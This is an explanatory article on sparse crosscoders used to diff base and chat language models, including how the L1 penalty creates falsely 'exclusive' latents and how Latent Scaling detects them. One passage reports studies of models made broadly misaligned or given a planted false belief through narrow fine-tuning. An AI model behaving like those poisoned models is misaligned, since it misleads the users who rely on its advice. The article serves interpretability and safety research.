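# Crosscoder designs for comparing base and chat language models

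## How a crosscoder compares a base model with a chat model

A crosscoder compares the internal workings of two neural networks by learning one dictionary of concepts from both at once. For each concept, it stores how much the concept contributes in each network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Researchers have since used it mostly to find out what changes inside a language model when its developer turns it into a chat assistant.

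A developer trains the base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Without further training, the base model continues whatever text it receives. To make the chat model, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model, training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of the detailed work on crosscoders uses Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Gemma 2 2B it, a small pair that Google released openly.

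### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector for every token, called an activation. This is a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 entries.

Concepts are hard to read from the raw numbers in an activation vector. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, one element of the learned dictionary, and the number there is the latent's activation on that input. The decoder multiplies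 each active latent's activation by a fixed direction, called its decoder vector, and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. The SAE is trained to rebuild activation vectors accurately while keeping few latents active. Ideally, each latent represents something a person can name, such as a request for a summary.

Three numbers describe how well such a dictionary works. L0 sparsity is the average number of latents active on one input. The fraction of variance explained measures how much better the reconstructed activations fit the originals than the average activation does, with 100% for a perfect fit. The third number is the share of dead latents, which never or almost never fire and so waste space in the dictionary. One of the crosscoders trained on the Gemma pair in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives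 an idea of typical values. It had 73,728 latents, of which 8.1% were dead. On held-out text, about 101 latents were active per token, and together they explained 84.4% of the variance. The remaining 15.6% is reconstruction error, which no latent accounts for.

A latent that fires on a topic may still have no influence on what the model does. Steering is the standard check. The experimenter adds the latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the output. Minder and colleagues scale the addition by the latent's largest observed activation, $a_{\max}$, and an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

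$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, a_{\max} \, d$$

### Why a comparison might be easier than a full explanation

Explaining everything a language model computes is a huge task, and most of what it computes (grammar, facts, arithmetic) was there before fine-tuning. Programmers handle a similar problem in large programs by reviewing only the lines that changed since the last version. Doing the same for neural networks is called model diffing, an idea Lindsey and colleagues trace to an OpenAI team in 2018. It could let an auditor who trusts an earlier model concentrate on what is new.

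The approach is useful only if the changes are few. Minder and colleagues expect them to be limited in scope because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. In partial support, Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuned models keep using the base model's mechanisms, and that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned version. But Minder and colleagues also write that conclusive evidence is still lacking. If fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model had, a method that reports thousands of new concepts deserves some suspicion.

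### One activation, two decoder vectors

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and collect each model's activation at the same layer and token. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) did this for the Gemma pair. The next step can be pictured as joining the two activations end to end into one vector of double length and training an SAE on it, as described in the discussion below the post.

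Written out, with $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ for the two models' activations on an input $x$, the activation of latent $j$ is

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the latent's encoder vectors, $b_j$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Both models feed into the sum, but only one number comes out. The decoder then uses that number twice:

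$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The hats mark reconstructed activations, and $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{chat}}$ are constant offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models while encouraging sparsity. The original design does this with an L1 penalty, to which each latent contributes its activation times the sum of its two decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors).

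Because the two models share $f_j(x)$, a latent cannot be on for the chat model and off for the base model. Any difference between the models has to show up in the directions or lengths of the decoder vectors. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10, its chat decoder vector has length 1 and its base decoder vector has length 0.2. It then adds a vector of length 10 to the rebuilt chat activation and a vector of length 2 to the rebuilt base activation. If the base decoder vector had length zero, the latent would add nothing to the rebuilt base activation, however strongly it fired.

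Crosscoders are attractive for model diffing because the relative lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors should show which model uses it. A latent for a concept that only the chat model uses doesn't help reconstruct base activations, so training should shrink its base decoder vector towards zero. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder length: base-specific, shared and chat-specific. Out of a million latents, each model had between four and five thousand that were specific to it.

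### Two scores and their cutoffs

Papers turn the two lengths into a single score, and two formulas are in circulation. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

Others, among them Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, use the relative decoder norm, which is the chat vector's share of the combined length:

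$$R = \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d^{\text{base}}\|}$$

The two scores are different quantities that agree at only three points. Both are 0 when only the base vector has nonzero length, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 when only the chat vector has nonzero length.

To convert between $\Delta$ and $R$ for a latent that leans towards the chat model, let $r$ be the base length divided by the chat length. Then $\Delta = 1 - r/2$ and $R = 1/(1+r)$, so $R = 1/(3 - 2\Delta)$. For a latent that leans towards the base model, the same formulas hold with the two models swapped and each score replaced by 1 minus that score.

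The choice of formula matters because every paper needs a cutoff for calling a latent exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues label a latent chat-only when $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, which lets the base vector be up to 20% as long as the chat vector. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require $R$ above 0.95, which allows only about 5%. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two separately trained networks of different designs rather than a base and a chat model. They used a $\Delta$ cutoff of 0.7, so a latent they call "exclusive" to one model can have a vector up to 60% as long in the other.

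| Work | Score and cutoff | Longest weaker vector allowed | Same cutoff on the other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ above 0.95 | 5% of the stronger | $\Delta$ = 0.97 |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ of 0.9 or more | 20% of the stronger | $R$ = 0.83 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ above 0.7 | 60% of the stronger | $R$ = 0.63 |

Changing the threshold can completely change a result. Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents in one of their crosscoders. They list scores for fifteen, including the top-ranked one, but appear to have printed one minus each score, such as 0.047 where their definition would give 0.953. On that reading, the most chat-leaning latent in the dictionary still has a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector. Its $R$ is 0.91, so the 0.95 rule would reduce the count from 134 to zero.

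Counts of chat-specific and base-specific latents can differ even for the same crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues reported roughly 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents in their crosscoder of 16,384 latents. Minder and colleagues analysed the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-specific, 98 base-specific and 14,652 shared latents, plus 1,369 that fit none of these categories.

Other choices also make counts hard to compare. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, set the cutoffs for each crosscoder by fitting a statistical model to its score distribution, so the meaning of "exclusive" changes from run to run. Their "base" models had also been instruction-tuned, so the comparison is between two assistants. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the Gemma chat model than in its base model, which shifted their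 whole score distribution towards the chat end. A count of exclusive latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula, the cutoff and the pair of models used.

The score is at least accurate when the two models are identical. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained their variant of the crosscoder on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Among the latents free to differ between the copies, the relative decoder norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the two vectors of a latent never differed in length by more than about 3%. This rules out the worry that training noise alone produces exclusive latents, but latents could still be mislabeled when the two models differ.

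### What "exclusive" can mean

A statement such as "this latent is exclusive to the chat model" can make three different claims, and the literature slides between them.

The weakest claim that a latent is exclusive to the chat model concerns only the dictionary. It says that the latent's base decoder vector has zero length, which anyone with the trained crosscoder can check directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) defines exclusivity this way and reports that standard crosscoders almost never produce a norm of exactly zero. In practice, then, the claim means that one vector is much shorter than the other. In the paper's comparison of a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.888, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

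A stronger claim is that the latent's direction is absent from the base model's activations when the latent fires. A short base vector makes this plausible but does not establish it, because a dictionary only approximates the model. The direction may be in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, or other latents may already supply it on the base side, leaving this one with nothing to add. Minder and colleagues asked whether a latent with zero base norm must be specific to the chat model, and tested this on the activations with a least-squares method they call Latent Scaling.

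Jiralerspong and Bricken built a different check that also avoids decoder norms. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, and had a language model rate the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. They subtracted this rating from 6, so a high score means that the latent's effect did not transfer to the second model. This is useful evidence, but a poor map would also produce high scores.

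The strongest claim is that the base model lacks the concept altogether. This is usually what people want to know, and Lindsey and colleagues interpreted their model-specific latents this way, as features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". Neither a short decoder vector nor a missing direction is enough to support this claim, because the base model might encode the same concept along another direction, or have it available but not use it on the text in question.

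Experiments by Kassem and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. They studied models that other researchers had made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of bad advice, such as risky financial tips. Using a crosscoder, they found a latent associated much more strongly with the fine-tuned model than with the original. But steering the original model with this latent made it misbehave too, so they concluded that the original model already had the capability, though it was normally inactive.

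That conclusion may go a little too far. In another of their tests, fine-tuning had planted the false belief that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when steered with the corresponding latent. It seems odd to say that the original model had held this made-up belief all along. Steering shows that a model's later layers can act on a direction when someone supplies it. Neither steering nor a crosscoder shows whether the earlier layers ever produce that direction on their own. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot use the crosscoder architecture to distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from one that the base model already had and that now fires in different places.

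## How the L1 penalty produces model-exclusive latents

Whether a crosscoder finds exclusive latents at all depends on how its training objective treats the two decoder norms. In the original design by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises this loss, averaged over all inputs $x$:

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

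The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors in the two models. The last term is the L1 penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$. (The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values.)

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder norms so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty counted activations alone, training could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. A latent's activation times its decoder norm for a model is the length of the vector it adds to that model's reconstruction, and this rescaling doesn't change that length. The latent in the earlier example fired with strength 10 and had decoder norms of 1 and 0.2. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, it contributes 10 × (1 + 0.2) = 12 to the penalty, of which 2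 comes from the base model's decoder norm.

### Adding the norms or joining the vectors

The picture of a crosscoder as an SAE trained on joined activations is accurate except for this penalty. Minder and colleagues show that the two rebuild activations in the same way. But an ordinary SAE would treat a latent's two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise its length:

$$\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

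Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem the natural choice, but they used the sum of the norms in all their experiments.

The two formulas penalize short vectors very differently. For a latent with a chat norm of 1 and a base norm of 0, raising the base norm to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the joined norm, which grows from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$. Raising it to 0.01 instead adds 0.01 and about 0.00005. The joined norm therefore adds almost no penalty for the first small increase from zero, whereas the sum adds the same penalty for a given increase however short the base vector already is, and a small gain in reconstruction may never outweigh it.

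It's possible to work out where the cutoff falls in a simplified case. Suppose that on some input a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and one of length $c$ to the base activation. Suppose also that a single latent has learned the right direction in both models and that no other latent interferes. If this latent adds lengths $u$ and $w$ to the rebuilt chat and base activations, its part of the loss is

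$$(1-u)^2 + (c-w)^2 + \lambda(u + w)$$

For $\lambda$ below 2, the minimum is at $u = 1 - \lambda/2$ and $w = \max(0,\ c - \lambda/2)$. The penalty takes the same fixed length, $\lambda/2$, off both vectors, and a base vector shorter than that disappears entirely. With the joined norm, the penalty shortens both vectors by the same proportion, so their ratio stays correct. For $\lambda = 0.6$, the results are:

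| True base length (chat length 1) | Learned chat and base lengths, sum | $\Delta$, sum | Learned chat and base lengths, joined norm | $\Delta$, joined norm (the true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 and 0 | 1 | 0.70 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 and 0.18 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.73 and 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.5 |

Under the sum, a concept that the base model represents at a quarter of the chat model's strength gets the same score as one that the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues later named this error Complete Shrinkage. The sum also moves the concept at half strength towards the chat end, from 0.75 to 0.86, while concepts that are equally strong in both models stay at 0.5. The penalty can therefore turn a smooth spread of true ratios into separate clusters. The cutoff also rises with $\lambda$, so raising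 $\lambda$ to get a sparser dictionary should produce more exclusive latents, other things being equal.

In this idealised case, the joined norm also gives a base norm of zero when the concept is absent from the base model. In practice, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that computing the norm over both models together doesn't produce exclusive latents. This is likely because most concepts are present at least weakly in both the chat model and the base model it came from, and representing the weaker trace adds almost nothing to the joined norm.

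### Why Anthropic chose the sum

Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because they found that it gave a mix of shared and model-specific latents, whereas the joined norm tended to give only shared ones.

Their other reason came from crosscoders they had designed to read several layers of a single model at once. They wanted to compare the loss of one such crosscoder with the total loss of separate SAEs, one for each layer. Under the sum, a latent with a decoder norm of 1 in each of two layers has a penalty weight of 2, the same as two separate latents with a norm of 1. Under the joined norm, its weight is only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The crosscoder's loss would then be lower simply because its latents spread across layers.

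The L1 penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for both models or with a separate latent for each. This allows a fair comparison with SAEs, but it also makes Latent Decoupling possible when the crosscoder compares two models.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the joined norm achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents than the sum does, and they suggest using it when nobody needs latents specific to a layer or model. If researchers choose a penalty because it yields exclusive latents, finding such latents is weak evidence about the models. It would be more informative to know what the latents represent and whether the base model's activations really lack them.

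### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues presented their results as preliminary, like those a team might share at a lab meeting. They found four to five thousand exclusive latents for each model, about 1% of the dictionary in total, which fits the hope that fine-tuning changes little. The latents divided into three groups so cleanly that they called the division remarkable.

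Three groups also appeared in a comparison that involved no fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the input and output of an MLP, the block in each layer of a language model that transforms each token's activation separately. By relative decoder norm, the latents again fell into clear input-specific, shared, and output-specific groups. The three-peaked shape is therefore not in itself a sign of fine-tuning. The groups could be real, since an MLP may well compute new concepts, but the arithmetic above shows how the penalty could sharpen the peaks.

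Some of the exclusive latents were easy to interpret. Among the base-specific ones, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning could plausibly suppress such a latent. However, they had picked these examples by hand, and they could not immediately interpret most of the eight to ten thousand exclusive latents, though they gave no exact count. When they instead chose a token of interest and looked at which latents fired there, they often found clearly interpretable ones.

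The shared latents behaved more as expected. Almost all of them had two decoder vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that each latent stands for the same concept in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, the two directions had little similarity or were even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these existing concepts in new ways, but did not investigate further.

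### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers could not examine these latents. In the same month, Kissane and colleagues released a crosscoder for the middle layer of the two Gemma models and their training code. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They chose their settings based on experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically.

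On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Kissane and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted text when the reconstructions replaced their real activations. The reconstructions recovered about 95% of the performance that the models lose when the activations at that layer are set to zero. Kissane and colleagues judged the crosscoder good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

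The main result held up, as the latents again formed three groups and most of the shared ones had aligned decoder vectors. A few did not, as in Claude. Minder and colleagues counted 89% of the latents as shared, 1.6% as chat-only and 0.6% as base-only. Kissane and colleagues had also found more chat-only than base-only latents, though their counts were lower, whereas Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers. They did not know whether the imbalance came from the Gemma models or from their training setup.

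Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and, like Anthropic, showed the most interesting ones. A shared latent fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made both models more likely to close the bracket. A chat-specific latent fired at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. A base-specific latent seemed to fire when the assistant was starting its reply. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might need to replace outdated representations of user-assistant conversations. That may be right, but these two exclusive latents don't clearly show that one model has a concept the other lacks, because both models appear to represent the switch from user to assistant.

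A reader's comment below the post suggested another way a base-specific latent could arise. Fine-tuning might make a concept active all the time in the chat model. Its contribution would then be constant, so the crosscoder could absorb it into the chat model's offset, $b^{\text{chat}}$, which the L1 penalty does not apply to. The penalty would then drive the latent's chat decoder vector close to zero, making it look as if fine-tuning had deleted the concept. Nobody tested this on the Gemma crosscoder.

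Kissane and colleagues may also have undercounted chat-only latents because of how they formatted the conversations. Gemma's chat model is designed for a template of special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. They left the template out because it often breaks the base model, which has not learned to handle it, and giving it only to the chat model would have meant that the two models received different tokens. They instead labelled the turns with the words "User" and "Assistant", though they suspected that some chat-specific latents fire more often on the special tokens.

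Later evidence supports that suspicion. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the template, using a different sparsity method. In that crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, and a crosscoder that never sees those tokens can't learn latents for them. Minder and colleagues named the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the low count. Their L1 crosscoder had a dictionary four and a half times as large, and 4.3% of its latents were chat-only. If 40% of those also depended on the template, removing them would still leave 2.6%, well above the 1.6% in the replication. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from another design, but it suggests that the missing template doesn't fully explain the low count.

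### From exclusive latents to new concepts

By the end of October 2024, two teams had found the same three groups of latents in different families of models, including exclusive latents that seemed to concern conversations with an assistant. This suggested that chat-only latents represent concepts that fine-tuning added and base-only latents represent concepts it removed. Lindsey and colleagues had designed their experiment with this interpretation in mind. Kissane and colleagues more cautiously described exclusive latents as possible "hooks" for finding the parts of a model that fine-tuning meaningfully changes.

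Lindsey and colleagues had pointed out an alternative to the crosscoder, which is to apply an SAE trained on the base model to the fine-tuned model and see which existing latents fire in new places. This describes fine-tuning as a new use of old concepts, whereas a crosscoder describes it through concepts that belong to one model. They suspected that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total training computation, but said more work was needed to determine when each description is more natural.

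Minder's team later spelled out the reasoning behind the crosscoder reading in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025): a concept that exists only in the fine-tuned model should have a base decoder norm of zero. This holds under either form of the penalty in the simplified case above. But inferring from a trained crosscoder that a concept is exclusive to the chat model requires the converse, that the base decoder norm falls to zero *only* when the base model lacks the concept. The L1 loss does not guarantee this, because the norm can also fall to zero when the concept is weak in the base model. When Minder's team tested the converse on their own L1 crosscoder, it failed for most of the chat-only latents, which were present in both models at different strengths.

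## False exclusivity in L1 crosscoders and how to detect it

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that an L1 crosscoder for the Gemma pair produced thousands of chat-only latents, but most looked like noise, which cast doubt on the chat-only labels. One possible explanation was false exclusivity, in which a latent's decoder norms make it look exclusive to the chat model although the base model's activations also contain it. In the full paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 loss can cause this, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and developed a test for both.

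### Complete Shrinkage

Complete Shrinkage occurs when the L1 penalty shrinks a weak but real base decoder vector to zero. In the simplified case above, the penalty shortens every vector by $\lambda/2$. Researchers already knew of a milder form in SAEs, where an L1 penalty makes reconstructed activations too small.

If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the crosscoder with $\lambda = 0.6$ stores it at strength 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so its relative norm difference is 1.

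Keeping a short base vector would increase the loss. With no base vector, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. A vector of length 0.1 would lower the squared error to 0.04 but add 0.06 in penalty, for a total of 0.10.

The base model's activation still contains the concept, however. Because the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, the concept becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error, which can be tested for its presence.

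### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling can affect even a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder stores the concept twice, once in a latent that only rebuilds chat activations and once in a latent that only rebuilds base activations. Suppose the concept fires with strength 10 and its direction has length 1:

| Latent | Length added to chat activation | Length added to base activation | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
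|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 10 | 10 | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 |
| Pair: chat latent | 10 | 0 | 10 × (1 + 0) = 10 |
| Pair: base latent | 0 | 10 | 10 × (0 + 1) = 10 |

The pair gives the same reconstruction as the shared latent, with the same total penalty of 20, but uses two active latents instead of one. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, one latent wrongly appears to be chat-only and the other base-only.

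The two models may also use a concept in partly different contexts, a case Minder and colleagues describe in general terms. As a made-up example, suppose a concept represents declining a request. Both models use it when a character in a story says no, but only the chat model uses it when a user asks for something harmful, and only the base model uses it in transcripts of parliamentary debates.

For a human reader, the clearest dictionary would have a separate latent for each of these three situations: a shared one, a chat-only one and a base-only one. But the crosscoder can again manage with a pair. The chat latent fires whenever the chat model uses the concept, and the base latent fires whenever the base model does. At strength 10, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

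| Context | Three latents: number active, penalty | Pair: number active, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both models use the concept | 1 active, 20 | 2 active, 20 |
| Only the chat model uses it | 1 active, 10 | 1 active, 10 |
| Only the base model uses it | 1 active, 10 | 1 active, 10 |

The losses are equal again, but the pair now uses two latents instead of three. A crosscoder has a fixed number of latents, so it can use the spare one for another concept and lower its loss. Training therefore favors the pair in this case.

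The pair is also easier to encode. A chat latent only has to detect the concept in the chat activation. A latent for the shared context would have to fire only when both models represent the concept, but each latent computes just a weighted sum of the two activations, with negative results set to zero. With equal weights, a concept at strength 5 in both models gives the same sum as one at strength 10 in the chat model alone, so the latent fires equally strongly in both cases.

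The chat latent's label is then partly true. It really is exclusive to the chat model on harmful requests, but not in stories.

Which of the two errors occurs depends on how the models differ. If a concept is weak in the base model everywhere, Complete Shrinkage should be more likely, because the penalty would shrink a separate base latent's vector to zero as well. If the concept is strong in the base model but appears in fewer contexts, Latent Decoupling should be more likely, because a separate base latent reduces the loss. For example, with $\lambda = 0.6$, rebuilding a vector of length 1 at length 0.7 reduces the loss on that input from 1 to 0.51.

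### How Latent Scaling works

Latent Scaling ignores the base decoder vector and looks for the latent in the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues adapted the idea from a method that Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had developed to correct shrinkage in SAEs. They take the latent's chat decoder vector, multiply it by the latent's activation on each input, and find the single factor $\beta$ that makes the result fit the base activations best. For any set of target vectors $y(x_i)$, the factor minimises

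$$\sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x_i) \right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the target points along the latent's direction, with more weight on inputs where the latent fires strongly. Inputs where it doesn't fire have no effect. A factor of 1 means the target contains the latent at the strength the crosscoder gives it in the chat model, and a factor of 0 means it contains none of the latent.

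A latent that is truly specific to the chat model should have a factor near 0 in the base activations. But because of superposition, its direction may overlap with those of other concepts that are active at the same time, which can push the factor above 0. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate the factor for the chat activations too and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

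A ratio near 0 suggests a chat-specific latent, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the latent is equally present in both models.

This overall ratio can expose a false label but doesn't show which error caused it. To find out, they use the fact that every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its reconstruction error. They calculate the same kind of ratio for each part:

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

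In Complete Shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is high. In Latent Decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model, so the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ is high. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

The reconstruction used to compute the error has to leave out the latent's own contribution. Otherwise, a latent that reconstructed the chat activation perfectly would leave no chat error to compare with.

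In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes a vector of length 0.7 to the chat reconstruction. Without it, the chat error contains the whole concept, with length 1, and the base error contains 0.3. The chat factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the base factor is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The error ratio is 0.3, which is above 0.2, so the latent fails the test even though its relative norm difference is exactly 1.

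Here are the results for this and four other cases, again with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a strength of 1 in the chat model:

| Concept in the base model | How the crosscoder stores it | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Chat latent only | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Strength 0.15 | Chat latent only | 0.15 | 0 | Yes |
| Strength 0.3 | Chat latent only | 0.3 | 0 | No |
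| Strength 1, in the same contexts | Pair | 0.3 | 1 | No |
| Strength 1, in 40% of the chat model's contexts | Pair | 0.12 | 0.4 | Yes |

The pair in the fourth row also has a high error ratio, although its main problem is Latent Decoupling. The penalty shortens the base latent's vector too, which leaves 0.3 of the concept in the base error. A high error ratio therefore does not prove Complete Shrinkage when the reconstruction ratio is also high.

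The last row is more worrying. In this simple setting, the reconstruction ratio is the share of the latent's contexts in which the base model also uses the concept, so a latent can pass the test even when the base model uses the concept at full strength in two fifths of them.

### The L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained their L1 crosscoder on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Using 50 million of those tokens, they then calculated both ratios for all 3,176 chat-only latents and for a sample of shared latents, whose ratios should be high.

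The chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios that overlapped substantially with those of the shared latents, which points to Latent Decoupling. They also had error ratios as high as about 0.5, which points to Complete Shrinkage. Most of them failed at least one of the two tests.

Minder and colleagues report ranks for a few individual latents, which we can use to estimate roughly how many failed. One latent, which fires on complex ethical questions, has an error ratio of 0.197, just under the cutoff, and ranks 404th from the lowest ratio. So only about 13% of the chat-only latents pass the error test, and no more than that can pass both tests. The estimate is slightly uncertain because the ranking ignores minus signs, so a latent with a strongly negative ratio would pass despite a poor rank.

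A stricter cutoff on the decoder norms would not solve the problem. Minder and colleagues checked where the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios ranked by relative norm difference, and found little relation between the two rankings. For example, a latent that fires when the chat model needs to reinterpret a user's request ranks 54th by error ratio but 3,143rd by relative norm difference. Raising the norm cutoff a little would have removed this latent and kept thousands with worse error ratios.

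The error ratio also rose with how often a latent fires, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orderings. For the reconstruction ratio, the correlation was 0.46. So in this crosscoder, the chat-only latents that fire most often tend to be the least trustworthy. A latent that is active in many contexts may have more chances to fire on a concept that the base model shares. The test itself doesn't seem to produce this correlation, since Minder and colleagues found none in their BatchTopK crosscoder.

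### Searching for paired latents

If Latent Decoupling happens, it should sometimes be possible to find both halves of a pair, one chat-only latent and one base-only latent. Minder and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent and the base decoder vector of each of the 1,437 base-only latents. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was above 0.9 in 109 pairs.

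Chance can't plausibly explain this, even though the search covered about 4.6 million combinations. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02.

To see whether the two latents in a pair fire together, Minder and colleagues gave each pair an activation divergence score. They call an activation high if it exceeds 70% of the highest activation that either latent reaches. The score is the share of inputs with at least one high activation on which the other latent stays below 30% of that same maximum. It is 0 if the latents always fire strongly together and 1 if they never do.

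About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped heavily, as in the simplest form of Latent Decoupling. The 60% may be somewhat too high, because the score measures both latents against the maximum of the stronger one. If one latent never exceeds a quarter of the other's maximum, the pair scores 1 even if the two always fire together.

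Pairs of latents that fire in different contexts are hard to classify. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different inputs. For such a pair, the chat-only latent can pass Latent Scaling because the base activations don't contain its direction when it fires. But the base model has that direction and uses it on other inputs, so it would be misleading to call the concept new. The change in where the model uses it may still be an important effect of fine-tuning.

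The 109 pairs include at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, far fewer than fail Latent Scaling, so they are direct evidence for only a small part of the problem. Latent Decoupling could still be widespread, because several base-side latents can together reconstruct a concept, and a search for single matching vectors would miss that.

### Other L1 crosscoders

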